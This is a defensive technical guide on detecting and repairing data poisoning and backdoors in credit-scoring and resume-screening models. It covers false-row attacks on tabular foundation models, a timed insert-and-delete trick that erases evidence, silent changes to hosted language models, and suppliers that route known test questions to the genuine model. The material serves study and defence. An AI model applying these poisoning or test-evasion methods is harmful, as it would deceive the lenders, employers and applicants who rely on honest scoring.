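Whenever the server loads the model, it should hash the model file, the settings and the data-preparation code, then compare the hashes with a signed list made when the model was approved. The lender should also run a few fixed applications through the whole live system and compare the scores with earlier ones. Boosted trees give the same score for the same input on the same software, so even a small difference needs an explanation.

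If a check fails, the lender can send applications to loan officers until it restores the approved version. The controls NIST is considering for these two steps are an automated response to integrity violations and fail-safe procedures.

The scoring service needs to read the model and the application and add entries to a log, but it doesn't need to edit records of past loans. NIST suggests limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. Staff who record outcomes shouldn't be able to submit unlimited test cases, because someone who had entered false records could check whether they had worked before telling a friend to apply.

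### Looking for impossible and repeated answers

Simple rules can reject impossible records, such as an applicant aged 19 with 20 years in the same job. They also stop triggers that use values outside a column's normal range. For resumes, the employer can expose hidden instructions and keywords by comparing the extracted text with what is visible on the page.

Searching for repeated combinations produces too many matches to be useful on its own. Suppose the lender's form has 30 columns, each with 50 equally common answers, and 2,000 people apply each month. Any two applicants have a 1 in 125,000 chance of giving the same answers in three particular columns. There are about 2 million pairs of applicants and 4,060 ways to choose three columns, so about 65,000 matches will occur by chance each month.

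The search works much better on a short list, such as the applications on which the lender's model disagrees with an independent model. If there are 80 of these a month, three of the applicants would share three answers by chance in only about 2% of months. Real answers are less evenly spread than this estimate assumes, so the lender should also check how common the combination is among all applicants. This method could catch someone who sells a trigger to many borrowers, but probably not someone who uses it only once.

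### Logs and human review

For each decision, the log should contain the time, the hash of the model, the cut-off, the original form, the column values the model received, the score and any change a loan officer made. Keeping both the form and the column values lets the lender detect tampering between the two. If the lender later discovers a trigger, it can search the log for applications that contain the trigger and rescore them with a clean model. Like the provenance database, the log should only accept additions.

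Many lenders would send scores near the cut-off, say between 12% and 18%, to a loan officer. This helps with uncertain cases but misses a backdoor that produces a score of 1%. Disagreement with an independent model is a better reason for review. The lender can also review a random sample of confident approvals, but a small sample will usually miss the backdoor. If ten borrowers use the trigger in a month, reviewing 2% of that month's approvals has an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

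### How stored records affect a tabular foundation model

A false record affects a tabular foundation model's predictions as soon as it enters the context, the set of labelled rows the model reads for each prediction. The predictions depend heavily on the labels. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), shuffling the labels reduced the share of variation in the outcome that one model explained from about 80% to zero.

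TabPFN, one of the leading models, ends with a weighted vote:

probability of default = Σ aⱼyⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 if the loan in row j defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid it. The weight aⱼ is the influence the model gives that row for this applicant, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, one row among 2,400 would hardly affect the prediction, but a row that closely resembles the applicant can get a large share of the total weight. TabICL, another leading model, converts the applicant's row into a list of numbers that also depends on the context, and a small neural network turns that list into a prediction.

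Alparslan tested how much a few false rows could change the predictions of both models. He used 30 public datasets with two possible outcomes and only numerical columns, and gave the models at most 2,400 rows of context. In the attack arm, he replaced one to five of these rows with exact copies of the case to be predicted, but with the wrong label. In the control arm, the copies had the correct label. He also trained the three conventional models discussed earlier on the same altered rows. The table shows the percentage of previously correct predictions that became wrong, and lists the results for a dataset called "credit" separately.

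| Model | One false row | Two | Three | One, "credit" only | Three, "credit" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 3% | 90% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 15% | 73% |
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 20% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The false label caused the damage, since correctly labelled copies reversed only one correct prediction in the whole experiment. A single correctly labelled copy fixed 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The attack barely affected other cases, where average AUC changed by at most 0.001.

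Logistic regression resisted attack best but was the least accurate without one, with an average AUC of 0.885, compared with about 0.96 for the two foundation models.

The credit results are based on only about 40 cases per model. A single false row usually failed in these cases, and TabPFN gave it an average of 5% of the vote or less. This offers a lender little reassurance, because a clerk who can add one row can probably add three.

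### Confident mistakes

In TabPFN, a false row also increases the influence of genuine rows with the same label. Across the datasets, when one copy reversed a prediction, it received an average of 31% of the vote. The share for genuine rows with the wrong label rose from 11% to 45%, leaving 23% for the correct answer. With three copies, the correct answer received 4%. A lender that reviews only uncertain scores would therefore miss most of these mistakes. In TabICL, the copy shifts the applicant's list of numbers towards the average for the wrong class.

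Tests with random errors can make these models look safer than they are. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that the version of TabICL Alparslan attacked tended to lose less performance than tree-based models when random labels replaced up to half the real ones. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), Hu and Ghelichi, who work in risk management at TD Bank, tested TabPFN with irrelevant columns and wrong labels and found that it increasingly concentrated on the useful columns. But an attacker can put several false labels on records that closely resemble one applicant's instead of scattering them.

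### Why the evidence can disappear

Suppose a clerk's friend applies for a loan at 10:00. At 10:05 the clerk adds three copies of the application to the loan table, labelled "repaid". The model approves the loan at 10:10, and the clerk deletes the copies at 10:15. Anyone who reruns the application the next day will get a refusal and find nothing wrong with the table.

This works only with a live context, meaning that the model reads the table as it stands at the moment of prediction. Alparslan describes three arrangements that can work this way:

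- a prediction function inside a database;
- an AI agent that collects the rows itself;
- a search tool that selects the rows most similar to the applicant.

The search tool would certainly select an exact copy, but the copy would then compete with the most similar genuine rows. He did not test that case.

The lender can avoid the problem by using a frozen context, a fixed set of rows that it has checked the same way as training data. It loses little, because with a 12-month definition of default it has to wait a year to learn that a new loan is good. An employer learns within weeks who got hired, so it has more reason to want a live context.

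If the context has to be live, the lender should log the rows behind each decision. A context of 2,400 rows and 30 columns takes about 0.6 megabytes at eight bytes per value, so 2,000 decisions a month would need only 1.2 gigabytes. If the database keeps every old version of a row, the log can record just the table version used for each decision. Alparslan adds that such a log may deter insiders who know that deleting a row won't remove the evidence.

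### Checking for copies of the applicant

Before each prediction, Alparslan's proposed check searches the context for rows that match the applicant in every column. It found every false copy in his experiment, but it also raised an alarm for about 2% of cases in the unaltered data. At that rate, a lender with 2,000 applications a month would get about 40 alarms. The rate was zero or almost zero on most datasets, including "credit", but reached 29% on a set of mammography records. Many of these matches are innocent, so an alarm is a reason to examine the stored row and its source before making a decision.

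An attacker could evade the check by changing the copied income by $1. Alparslan chose exact copies as the most conspicuous form of the attack and didn't test how well near copies work. His results also don't show what one false row would do in a context of 100,000 loans or in a table with categories.

The lender could widen the search to rows that almost match, but this would cause more false alarms. It could also score each applicant again without the five most similar rows and send the case to a loan officer if the decision changes. Removing genuine loans will sometimes change the decision too, so the lender should test both methods on past applications first.

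### When the supplier runs the model

An employer that uses a hosted model can't hash the weights to check for changes, so it may not notice what *Silent Updates* (2026) calls a silent update, an undisclosed change that materially affects what users experience. Many services let customers reduce random variation in the output by fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero, but neither setting guarantees that the model will stay the same.

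Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers, most of them hourly, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models over 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

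Most changes to live models are probably meant to cut costs or improve the service, but insiders have also tampered with them. Twice in 2025, xAI blamed rogue employees for changing its Grok chatbot's instructions. Accidents can also go unnoticed. Faults at Anthropic that year degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Scoring reference cases every day

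The employer can look for changes by scoring the same cases every day:

1. Choose 200 old resumes, replace the names, and include many that score close to the cut-off.
2. Score each one several times on the day of approval to measure ordinary variation.
3. Score them all again every day with the same settings.
4. Compare the scores and count how many decisions have changed.

Some variation is normal, because a hosted model's output can depend on which other requests the server is processing and which hardware it uses. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used a simple test that the employer can adapt:

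S = average over all resumes of |mean score today − mean score at approval|

To judge whether S is unusually large, the employer pools the scores from both days, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large. The researchers applied the test to the probabilities a model assigned to possible first words after the prompt "x". The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year. Only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on one large gateway provided these probabilities.

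If the supplier returns only "interview" or "reject", resumes near the cut-off are the most useful for detecting a change in the model. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues proved that small changes are easiest to detect when two answers are tied and the temperature is close to zero. A slight change in the weights can then make the model return one of the tied answers every time, whereas it won't affect the result if one answer is far ahead.

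Suppose that, on average, two of the employer's 200 decisions differ from the original ones on an ordinary day. If these differences are independent, eight or more will occur by chance on about one day every two and a half years. The employer could therefore set the alarm at eight and, when it goes off, have recruiters read every resume until it has retested the service.

Checks on live cases should count wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted applicants separately, because a model's mistakes can change while its accuracy stays the same. This happens if a resume screener starts rejecting ten good candidates and stops accepting ten poor ones. Commercial models do change over time. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested commercial services for speech, sentiment and facial expressions on the same data a year apart. Accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point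 in 12 of 36 comparisons. IBM's speech service lost seven points on one dataset, partly because it had started to mistake "four" for "five".

### What the reference cases can't reveal

Daily scoring can detect a change in the output but not its cause. It also can't detect a backdoor that was present at approval, because the original scores came from the backdoored model. For an open-weight model, the employer can compare the hosted version's answers with those from its own copy of the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made this comparison for four Llama models and found that 11 of 31 hosted versions gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights.

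Adding a backdoor later by fine-tuning may shift the reference scores even if none of the resumes contains the trigger. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, their test still detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. But an attacker could instead put in front of the model a separate program that responds only to the trigger, which would leave all 200 reference scores unchanged.

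A dishonest supplier could also recognise the reference cases. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplier that sends known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The supplier could also use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing such a test doesn't certify the service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

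The employer can make its reference cases harder to recognise by keeping 1,000 of them, choosing 200 at random each day, and mixing those with real applications in the same format. A stronger option is hardware that provides cryptographic evidence of which model is running. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but the supplier has to adopt it.

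## Updating the model with new data and new supplier versions

A model gets less accurate as the economy and the applicants change, so lenders and employers retrain it on recent records. Retraining can let in poisoned data even if the original training data was checked. The new records come from live applications and their outcomes, and some of the people who supply them may be trying to manipulate the model. If the first attempt fails, an attacker can watch the model's decisions, adjust, and try again before the next update.

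Suppose the lender adds 2,000 loans to its training table every month. These loans were made a year earlier and have just reached the end of the 12-month default window. The employer adds the results of its recent interviews and hires.

### Attacks on systems that kept learning

Vassilev and colleagues document three poisoning cases, all involving models that kept learning after release. None comes from lending or hiring. Tay learned directly from what people wrote to it. In the Gmail and VirusTotal cases, attackers exploited the way new records got their labels, which is closer to the risk lenders and employers face.

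Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that a message is not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, though Bursztein doesn't say how far any of them shifted the filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the simpler SpamBayes filter useless, or stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Gmail is a harder target because it combines several classifiers with a reputation system.

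VirusTotal lets people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine. Someone used a tool called metame to turn one ransomware file into many variants and uploaded them. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, some variants wouldn't run but were still labeled as the original ransomware family. *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the original write-up, reports that several security vendors applied this label. Agreement between vendors was therefore poor evidence that the labels were right. A lender that uses credit bureau data to label which borrowers defaulted could also be misled by agreement if two bureaus repeat one furnisher's false report.

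### Fake resumes on a job platform

The closest evidence from hiring is experimental. Yamashita, Tran and Lee (2024), in *Fake Resume Attacks*, studied models that job platforms use to predict a person's next employer from their career so far. The platform uses the predictions to recommend companies to job seekers and candidates to recruiters. They considered three attacks:

- promoting a company, so that the platform recommends it to more job seekers;
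- demoting a company, such as a competitor;
- promoting chosen job seekers, so that they appear on the shortlists of companies that would otherwise overlook them.

The data were 10,017 resumes of technology workers and 10,373 of business workers from the career platform FutureFit AI. The attacker could read users' profiles but not the platform's model, so it trained a substitute model to design the fake careers. Consecutive employers in a fake career had to be within three real job moves of each other to keep the career plausible.

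The table shows results for the technology data and NEMO, a model from LinkedIn. Each figure is the number of times the target companies appeared in users' top ten predictions after the attack, divided by the number before. A figure of 1 means no change. The last column shows results when the attacker promoted people who had never worked for a large company.

| Fake resumes added | Promoting small companies | Promoting large companies | Demoting small companies | Promoting job seekers to large companies |
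|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 1.32 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| 100 (1%) | 4.98 | 1.67 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| 500 (5%) | 15.46 | 3.80 | 0.73 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 23.17 | 3.36 | 0.61 | 3.80 |

Small companies were the easiest to promote, probably because few genuine careers include them. Small segments of the lender's table are easy to poison for the same reason. Demoting companies worked less well, and adding more fake resumes didn't reliably strengthen the effect. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the poisoning, since it rose by about 1% after further training whether the data included 1% fake resumes or none.

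In a combined dataset of about 20,000 resumes, Yamashita and colleagues found that 20 fake resumes made small companies 58% more visible and two made them 14% more visible. The 14% increase could be due to chance. In the main experiment, ten resumes from a cruder promotion attack made small technology companies 17% less visible, so random variation of that size seems normal. A large relative increase can also be a small change in practice if a company hardly ever appeared before the attack.

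An attacker could easily add false records to the new data, because accounts are easy to open and platforms seldom verify careers. In 2022, LinkedIn had about 1,000 profiles for nonexistent SpaceX engineers, though they aren't evidence that anyone poisoned training data.

On the platform, the label is the next job listed on the resume, so whoever invents the resume also chooses the label. The attack wouldn't transfer directly to the employer's screener, because a recruiter decides the label there. But if the employer finds candidates through a poisoned platform, the people it interviews will be a distorted selection, and their results will enter its next training batch.

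### How a bad model affects its own future data

A corrupted model affects which data the lender or employer can collect later, because lenders get repayment records only for loans they made and employers get results only for people they interviewed or hired.

Wrongful refusals can last indefinitely. Suppose an attacker adds 20 invented defaults to a segment of 200 loans with a true default rate of 10%. The apparent rate rises to 18.2%, the lender stops lending to the segment, and no new repayments arrive to correct the mistake. The lender could approve a random sample of the applicants its model declines, which would earn it an average of $50 a loan if the true risk is 10%. But bringing the apparent rate back down to 15% would take about 140 genuine loans, or nearly 12 years at one sampled loan a month. Checking the 20 defaults against the payment ledger would be much faster.

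Genuine repayment outcomes do eventually correct wrongful approvals, but slowly. In the earlier attack, 100 invented repayments lowered a segment's apparent default rate from 20% to 13.3%. If the lender now makes four loans a month there, it needs 100 genuine outcomes to bring the rate back to 15%. Making those loans takes 25 months, and the last one can't be labeled for another 12. By then the lender has made 148 loans in the segment and lost about $7,400. It could notice the problem sooner by counting borrowers who fall behind in their first few months, although four loans a month provide little evidence.

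The employer can have recruiters interview a few people the model rejected, chosen at random, and include the results in the next update.

### Bank fraud detectors that retrain every week or two

The feedback is tighter still when the model's own verdict becomes the label. If a bank's fraud detector accepts a transfer as legitimate, the transfer can enter the next training set with that label. Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated attacks on six such detectors using about 470,000 genuine transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker had access to 30 customers' accounts and two months to steal from them. Each round had four steps:

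1. Study the customer's past transfers.
2. Design a similar transfer to an account the attacker controls, and test it on a home-made copy of the detector.
3. Send the transfer if the copy accepts it.
4. Wait for the bank to retrain, then try larger amounts.

Attackers who knew nothing about the bank's detector stole between €42,000 and €350,000 on average, depending on the detector and their strategy, even though the bank caught a fraud against 54% to 91% of the victims. The frauds that got through made up less than 0.03% of all transactions. Losses in these tests were lowest with random forests and two to four times as high with boosted trees. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the weakest detector stole just over €1 million.

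Poisoning accounted for only part of what the attacker stole, because an accepted fraud also becomes part of the customer's spending history, which can make the next large transfer look normal even if the model's weights stay the same. The experiment compared retraining every week with retraining every two weeks, so it doesn't show how much the attacker would have stolen from a model that was never retrained.

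Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence. Before each retraining, the bank copies some genuine transfers and changes details such as the recipient's account and the internet address. It keeps the copies that fool the detector, labels them as fraud, and trains on them. With boosted trees, this almost completely stopped attackers who lacked full knowledge of the system. The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank can often clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer, but a lender that adapted this method might turn away more honest applicants.

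The lender is in a better position than these banks because its labels come from repayments and not from its own approvals.

### Telling drift from slow poisoning

Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how those cases relate to outcomes. For example, a recession can raise defaults among borrowers who used to be safe. The NSA treats drift and poisoned data as separate risks. According to CPO Magazine, the agency's guidance distinguishes them by speed, with drift reducing accuracy gradually and poisoning causing sharp changes. Speed is a reasonable basis for a first guess, but a factory closure can change repayments suddenly, and an attacker can poison data gradually.

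Suppose an insider replaces 10 random records in each monthly batch of 2,000 with invented loans labelled "repaid". A normal batch has about 200 defaults. On average, one of the ten replaced records was a default, so the expected number falls to 199. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about 13 in either direction:

√(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13.4

If the lender sets an alarm at twice this variation, the insider would have to replace about 270 records a month to shift the expected count that far.

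Alarms that monitor the applicants' features do no better. A common one in lending is the population stability index, which sorts cases into bands, such as ten ranges of the credit score, and compares each band's share of the new batch with its share of the old data:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

With ten equal bands, putting all ten false records in one band adds about 0.0002 to the index. Random variation in a clean batch of this size produces about 0.005, and many lenders don't investigate until the index reaches 0.1.

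Yet ten records a month are enough for a targeted attack. If the insider adds them all to the segment with 40 defaults among 200 loans, the segment will contain 70 extra records after seven months. Its apparent default rate will then be 40 in 270, or 14.8%, and the lender will start approving these applicants.

Counting new loans by segment would expose this attack in the first month, because the lender has been declining the segment and a batch should contain hardly any loans from it. Invented defaults are harder to spot in a segment that the lender approves. Suppose such a segment has 200 past loans, a 10% default rate and four new loans a month. Adding one invented default a month would push the default rate above the 15% cut-off after 16 months, and no single month would look strange. But over those 16 months, the segment would show about 22 defaults among 80 new loans, including the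 invented ones, when 8 would be normal.

The lender should add up each segment's results from a fixed starting date. If it compares each batch only with the previous one, the effects of a slow attack become part of the baseline. A real downturn could produce the same 22 defaults, so staff still have to check whether the loans exist and whether the borrowers missed their payments.

Limits on each source also work against slow attacks if they apply to everything the source has contributed so far. Ten loans are 0.5% of a batch and would pass almost any monthly limit. But if the 70 invented repayments all came through one broker, the earlier cap of 10% of a segment's weight, applied cumulatively, would keep the apparent default rate at 18%, however long the attack continued. Bursztein suggests giving less weight to each further record from the same source. If a broker's first loan in a segment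 counts fully, the second as a half, the third as a third and so on, the 70 loans together count as fewer than five.

### Approving an update

Besides limiting each source, Bursztein recommends comparing a new model with the old one and making it pass a fixed test before release. The lender can combine these precautions in a gate that every update has to pass:

1. Quarantine the new batch while staff screen the records and check the labels.
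2. Train a candidate model on the old table plus the new batch. The current model keeps making the decisions.
3. Score the same past applications with both models and list the segments where decisions change.
4. Test the candidate on a protected set of cases.
5. Run the candidate silently beside the current model, then let it decide a small share of applications, and increase the share in stages.
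6. Keep the old model, its settings and its training data in case the lender has to restore it.

If the lender quarantines each batch for another four months, it can also catch invented borrowers who pay until the default window closes and then disappear. By the end of those four months, someone who stopped paying in the thirteenth month will be 90 days behind.

Step 3 works better with more past applications. A segment that supplies 0.2% of applicants has about four applications in a month, and staff could easily overlook four changed decisions. A year's applications include 48 from that segment, and if nearly all of them change from "decline" to "approve", the pattern is hard to miss. Decisions for segments close to the cut-off will sometimes change for innocent reasons, so staff should check which new records caused the change and where they came from. They should also compare approval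 rates between demographic groups.

Bursztein calls the protected set a "golden dataset" and recommends including both normal cases and known attacks. The lender's set could contain verified loans from every important segment and past frauds. The people and programs that prepare training batches shouldn't be able to edit the set, because an attacker who can change both the batches and the set could make a poisoned model pass. The set will slowly go out of date, so staff can add newer verified cases, but they should keep the old ones so that results stay comparable.

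Running the new model without using its decisions, which engineers call a dark launch, can reveal crashes, missing data and unexpected decisions before they affect anyone. Gradual release mainly limits losses and can miss faults that affect small segments. If the new model decides 10% of applications for three months, it will handle only about one applicant from a segment that has four a month. If that applicant gets a loan, any default may come long after the release is complete.

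### A supplier's new version

A new version of the employer's text model should pass the same checks as the old one, even if the supplier is the same and the old version caused no trouble. The weights are different, so the earlier backdoor tests no longer apply, and someone may have taken over the supplier's account since the last release. The employer should check the signature and files again, then fine-tune the new version in isolation.

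A company updating its resume screener should change only one thing at a time. If it switches to the supplier's new weights and adds 3,000 recent applications in the same update, it can't tell which change affected the screener's decisions. It is better to fine-tune the new version on the 20,000 applications the company has already checked, compare the result with the current screener, and add the recent applications in a later update.

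A new base model can change many scores for harmless reasons, so comparing the old and new resume screeners will be noisier than after ordinary retraining. Suppose the two screeners disagree on 8% of 5,000 old applications. Recruiters could read all 400, but they should start with groups of resumes that share a school, employer or phrase and whose decisions all changed in the same direction. The comparison won't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the old resumes.

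With a hosted model, the employer can use this gate only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available for long enough. If the daily reference cases reveal an unannounced change, the employer should put the replacement through the gate as a new candidate. Updates to training libraries and data-preparation code should also go through the gate, since either could change what the model learns.

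### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining keeps a model closer to current conditions and can bring in genuine records sooner after an attack. It also gives an attacker more attempts and leaves staff less time to inspect each batch. In the master's thesis *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura notes that constant retraining takes a lot of computing power, but that detectors perform worse when they are rarely retrained.

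The experiments don't show which retraining schedule is safer. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between weekly and two-weekly retraining. The main exception was a neural network facing an attacker with perfect knowledge, who stole almost twice as much when the bank retrained weekly. Ventura found that attackers who raised only the amount of each transfer were especially effective against detectors retrained every two weeks. Neither study compared retraining intervals of weeks with intervals of months, which is the choice most lenders face.

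Retraining every three months is probably better for the lender than retraining every month. The lender's newest labelled loans are already a year old, so waiting up to two months longer makes little difference. Combining three monthly batches also makes a steady attack easier to detect, because the number of false records triples while random variation grows by a factor of only about 1.7. But a poisoned model may stay in use longer, so the lender should be able to retrain early when it finds false records.

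The employer could retrain within weeks of each hiring round, but it has less reason to hurry than a bank facing new kinds of fraud every week. If the jobs haven't changed much, it can update the screener once or twice a year and spend the time between updates checking recruiters' decisions. A sudden change, such as hiring for a new occupation, would justify an earlier update, but the employer should still quarantine the new applications first.

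## Responding when poisoning is suspected

Suspicion can begin with one odd approval, an alarm during retraining or a tip-off about a dishonest broker. The lender should then respond in this order:

1. Copy the data, the model and the logs before anyone changes them.
2. Stop automatic retraining.
3. Move the affected decisions to loan officers or a simpler model.
4. Find the cause.
5. Rebuild the model.
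6. Review the decisions it made.

Most of these steps appear in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which covers language models and AI agents. The same sequence also suits a scoring model.

### Preserving evidence and limiting the damage

Investigators need the exact records the model was trained on, so staff who discover false labels should not correct them immediately. Under Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, anyone who reports an incident must not delete or modify relevant records. The lender should copy the loan table, model file, settings, training code and decision logs, along with the access logs that show who changed what. If a system automatically deletes old access logs, the lender must turn off that deletion.

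An employer that uses a hosted model should ask the supplier to keep the current version. The employer should also save the model's raw answers, because it may not be able to reproduce them later.

Automatic retraining has to stop because the next update could learn from decisions that the attack influenced. New records can wait in quarantine.

Having people make the decisions instead of the model takes a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 applications a month would take 500 hours, the work of about three full-time loan officers. If the problem affects only one segment with 20 applicants a month, the review takes only five hours. If the model has a backdoor, the lender can't narrow the review this way until it knows the trigger. A simpler model can take over some of the work, but only if it wasn't trained on the suspect records. The lender should decide in advance who has the authority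 to switch the model off.

### Tracing a bad decision to its source

The investigation needs at least one decision that is clearly wrong. Staff take its column values from the decision log and rescore them with the preserved model. If the new score differs from the logged one, someone may have replaced the model file or changed a setting. If the scores match but the column values don't match the application form, the fault is in the program that prepares the data. If everything matches, the model produced the bad decision, and staff check the training data next.

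Boosted trees train in minutes, so the lender can remove one source's records, retrain and see whether the decision changes. The earlier segment had 200 genuine loans, 40 of which defaulted, and 100 invented loans recorded as repaid, giving an apparent default rate of 13.3%. If the lender removes an honest broker's 20 loans, 4 of which defaulted, the rate falls to 12.9% and the model still approves the applicant. Removing the broker who supplied the invented loans instead raises the rate from 13.3% to 20%, and the model declines. With 50 brokers and five minutes per model, the search takes about four hours. It can fail if the attacker used several brokers, because removing any one of them may leave enough poisoned records to keep the decision unchanged.

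### Poison forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a search for neural networks that doesn't need to know where the records came from. It starts from the model, its complete training data and one wrong decision, including the exact input. It then works by elimination:

1. For each training record, calculate how the weights in the network's last layer would shift if training pushed the network to give every class the same probability for that record.
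2. Sort the records into two clusters with similar shifts.
3. Fine-tune the network so that it roughly forgets one cluster but keeps the rest.
4. If the network is still at least as confident in the wrong decision, treat that cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Split the remaining records again, and continue until no more clusters can be set aside.

In one test on small photographs, the training penalty for the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09, meaning the network was confident in that answer. Making the network forget a clean cluster of training images lowered the penalty to 0.02, while making it forget a poisoned cluster raised the penalty to 6.91.

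The researchers tested nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each test, at least 98.4% of the records they flagged were poisoned (the precision), and they found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned records (the recall). A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Eight of the tests used images. The ninth is closer to credit scoring because it used a malware detector trained on 600,000 files, each described by 2,351 values. In that test, precision was 99.2% and recall was 98.2%. Spectral signatures, which the researchers adapted for comparison, had a precision of only 2.1% and a recall of only 15.1% on the same attack.

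These results don't apply directly to boosted trees, which have no last layer of weights. Several of the image attacks also poisoned 10% of the training data, whereas 100 invented loans are 0.1% of the lender's table.

The method can also help distinguish poisoning from other errors. If forgetting either of the first two clusters weakens the wrong decision, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning didn't cause it. They tried this on ordinary mistakes and four kinds of evasion attack, and never mistook one for poisoning. But they warn that an attacker could design a wrong decision that leads investigators to an innocent data supplier. Before accusing a broker, the lender should confirm the source from its provenance records and have a person review the evidence.

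In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models that several organisations train together without pooling their records. The goal in that setting is to find the participants who supplied the poison.

### Influence estimates

Another approach ranks training records by their influence on the bad decision:

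influence of a record = penalty without the record − penalty with it

The penalty here is calculated as if the model's wrong answer were correct, so a record with a large positive influence supports that answer. Calculating every record's influence exactly requires retraining the model once per record. For 100,000 records, at five minutes per retraining, that would take almost a year.

For neural networks, researchers estimate a record's influence from copies of the weights saved during training, by checking whether the record pushed the weights in a direction that also favoured the wrong decision. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that common estimates miss records the model already predicts confidently, which can include poisoned ones, because such records barely push the weights. Their corrected estimate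 identified the poison almost perfectly in a speech attack and in a text attack that hid 50 false examples among 67,349 genuine ones, and found most of it in two image attacks. To use this method, an employer has to save several copies of the weights while fine-tuning its screener.

Hammoudeh and Lowd then remove the most influential records, retrain, and repeat until the model no longer makes the wrong decision. This doesn't prove that the removed records were false, because the process continues until the decision changes. Removing enough genuine repayments would also get an approved applicant declined. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the program may remove before a person investigates, since an attacker could plant records that provoke excessive deletion.

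Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted influence-estimation methods to boosted trees and tested them on 22 tabular datasets (*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, 2022). Their BoostIn method keeps each tree's splits fixed and estimates how a training record affected the values in the tree's leaves. It performed as well as or better than earlier methods in most tests and was more than 10,000 times faster than the leading earlier method.

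Retraining without one record at a time reliably found the single most influential record but was poor at finding influential groups, partly because removing even a few records can change the questions in the trees. When Brophy and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random, BoostIn was only slightly better at finding the flipped labels than listing the records with the highest penalties. That list would miss the invented repayments because their penalties are low. An influence estimate has a better chance of finding them, but none of the five tests included a targeted attack.

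### Four ways to repair the model

| Repair | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | A saved model from before the first false record | The poison is older than the saved model |
| Retrain without suspect records | The full training data and nearly all the bad records | Enough poison remains in the table |
| Fine-tune on clean data | A neural network and checked records | Targeted poison often survives |
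| Machine unlearning | Usually the bad records themselves | Results vary with the attack and the model |

Restoring an earlier version of the model is the fastest repair, but that version must have been trained before the poisoned records entered the training data. Suppose a broker began sending a lender false applications 30 months ago. If the lender waits 12 months to see whether each loan defaults, the first of those loans entered the training data 18 months ago. A lender that retrains every three months may have trained six versions on them before discovering the problem. Restoring a clean version doesn't remove the false records from the training data, so the next retraining would poison the model again.

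Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records is the best repair for boosted trees if the lender has found nearly all of those records. If it finds only 300 of the 400 loans used to plant the earlier backdoor, the retrained model could learn the same rule from the remaining 100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) makes this point about triggers in general.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen records without full retraining, which would appeal to an employer with a large text model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They supplied every poisoned record to each method and limited it to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method consistently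 matched retraining. Some worked against one attack but not another, or on images but not on text.

One of the eight was further training on the clean records. It worked well against poison meant to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, accuracy had fallen to 69.6%. Further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. It typically failed against targeted poison, even when the model's overall accuracy looked good.

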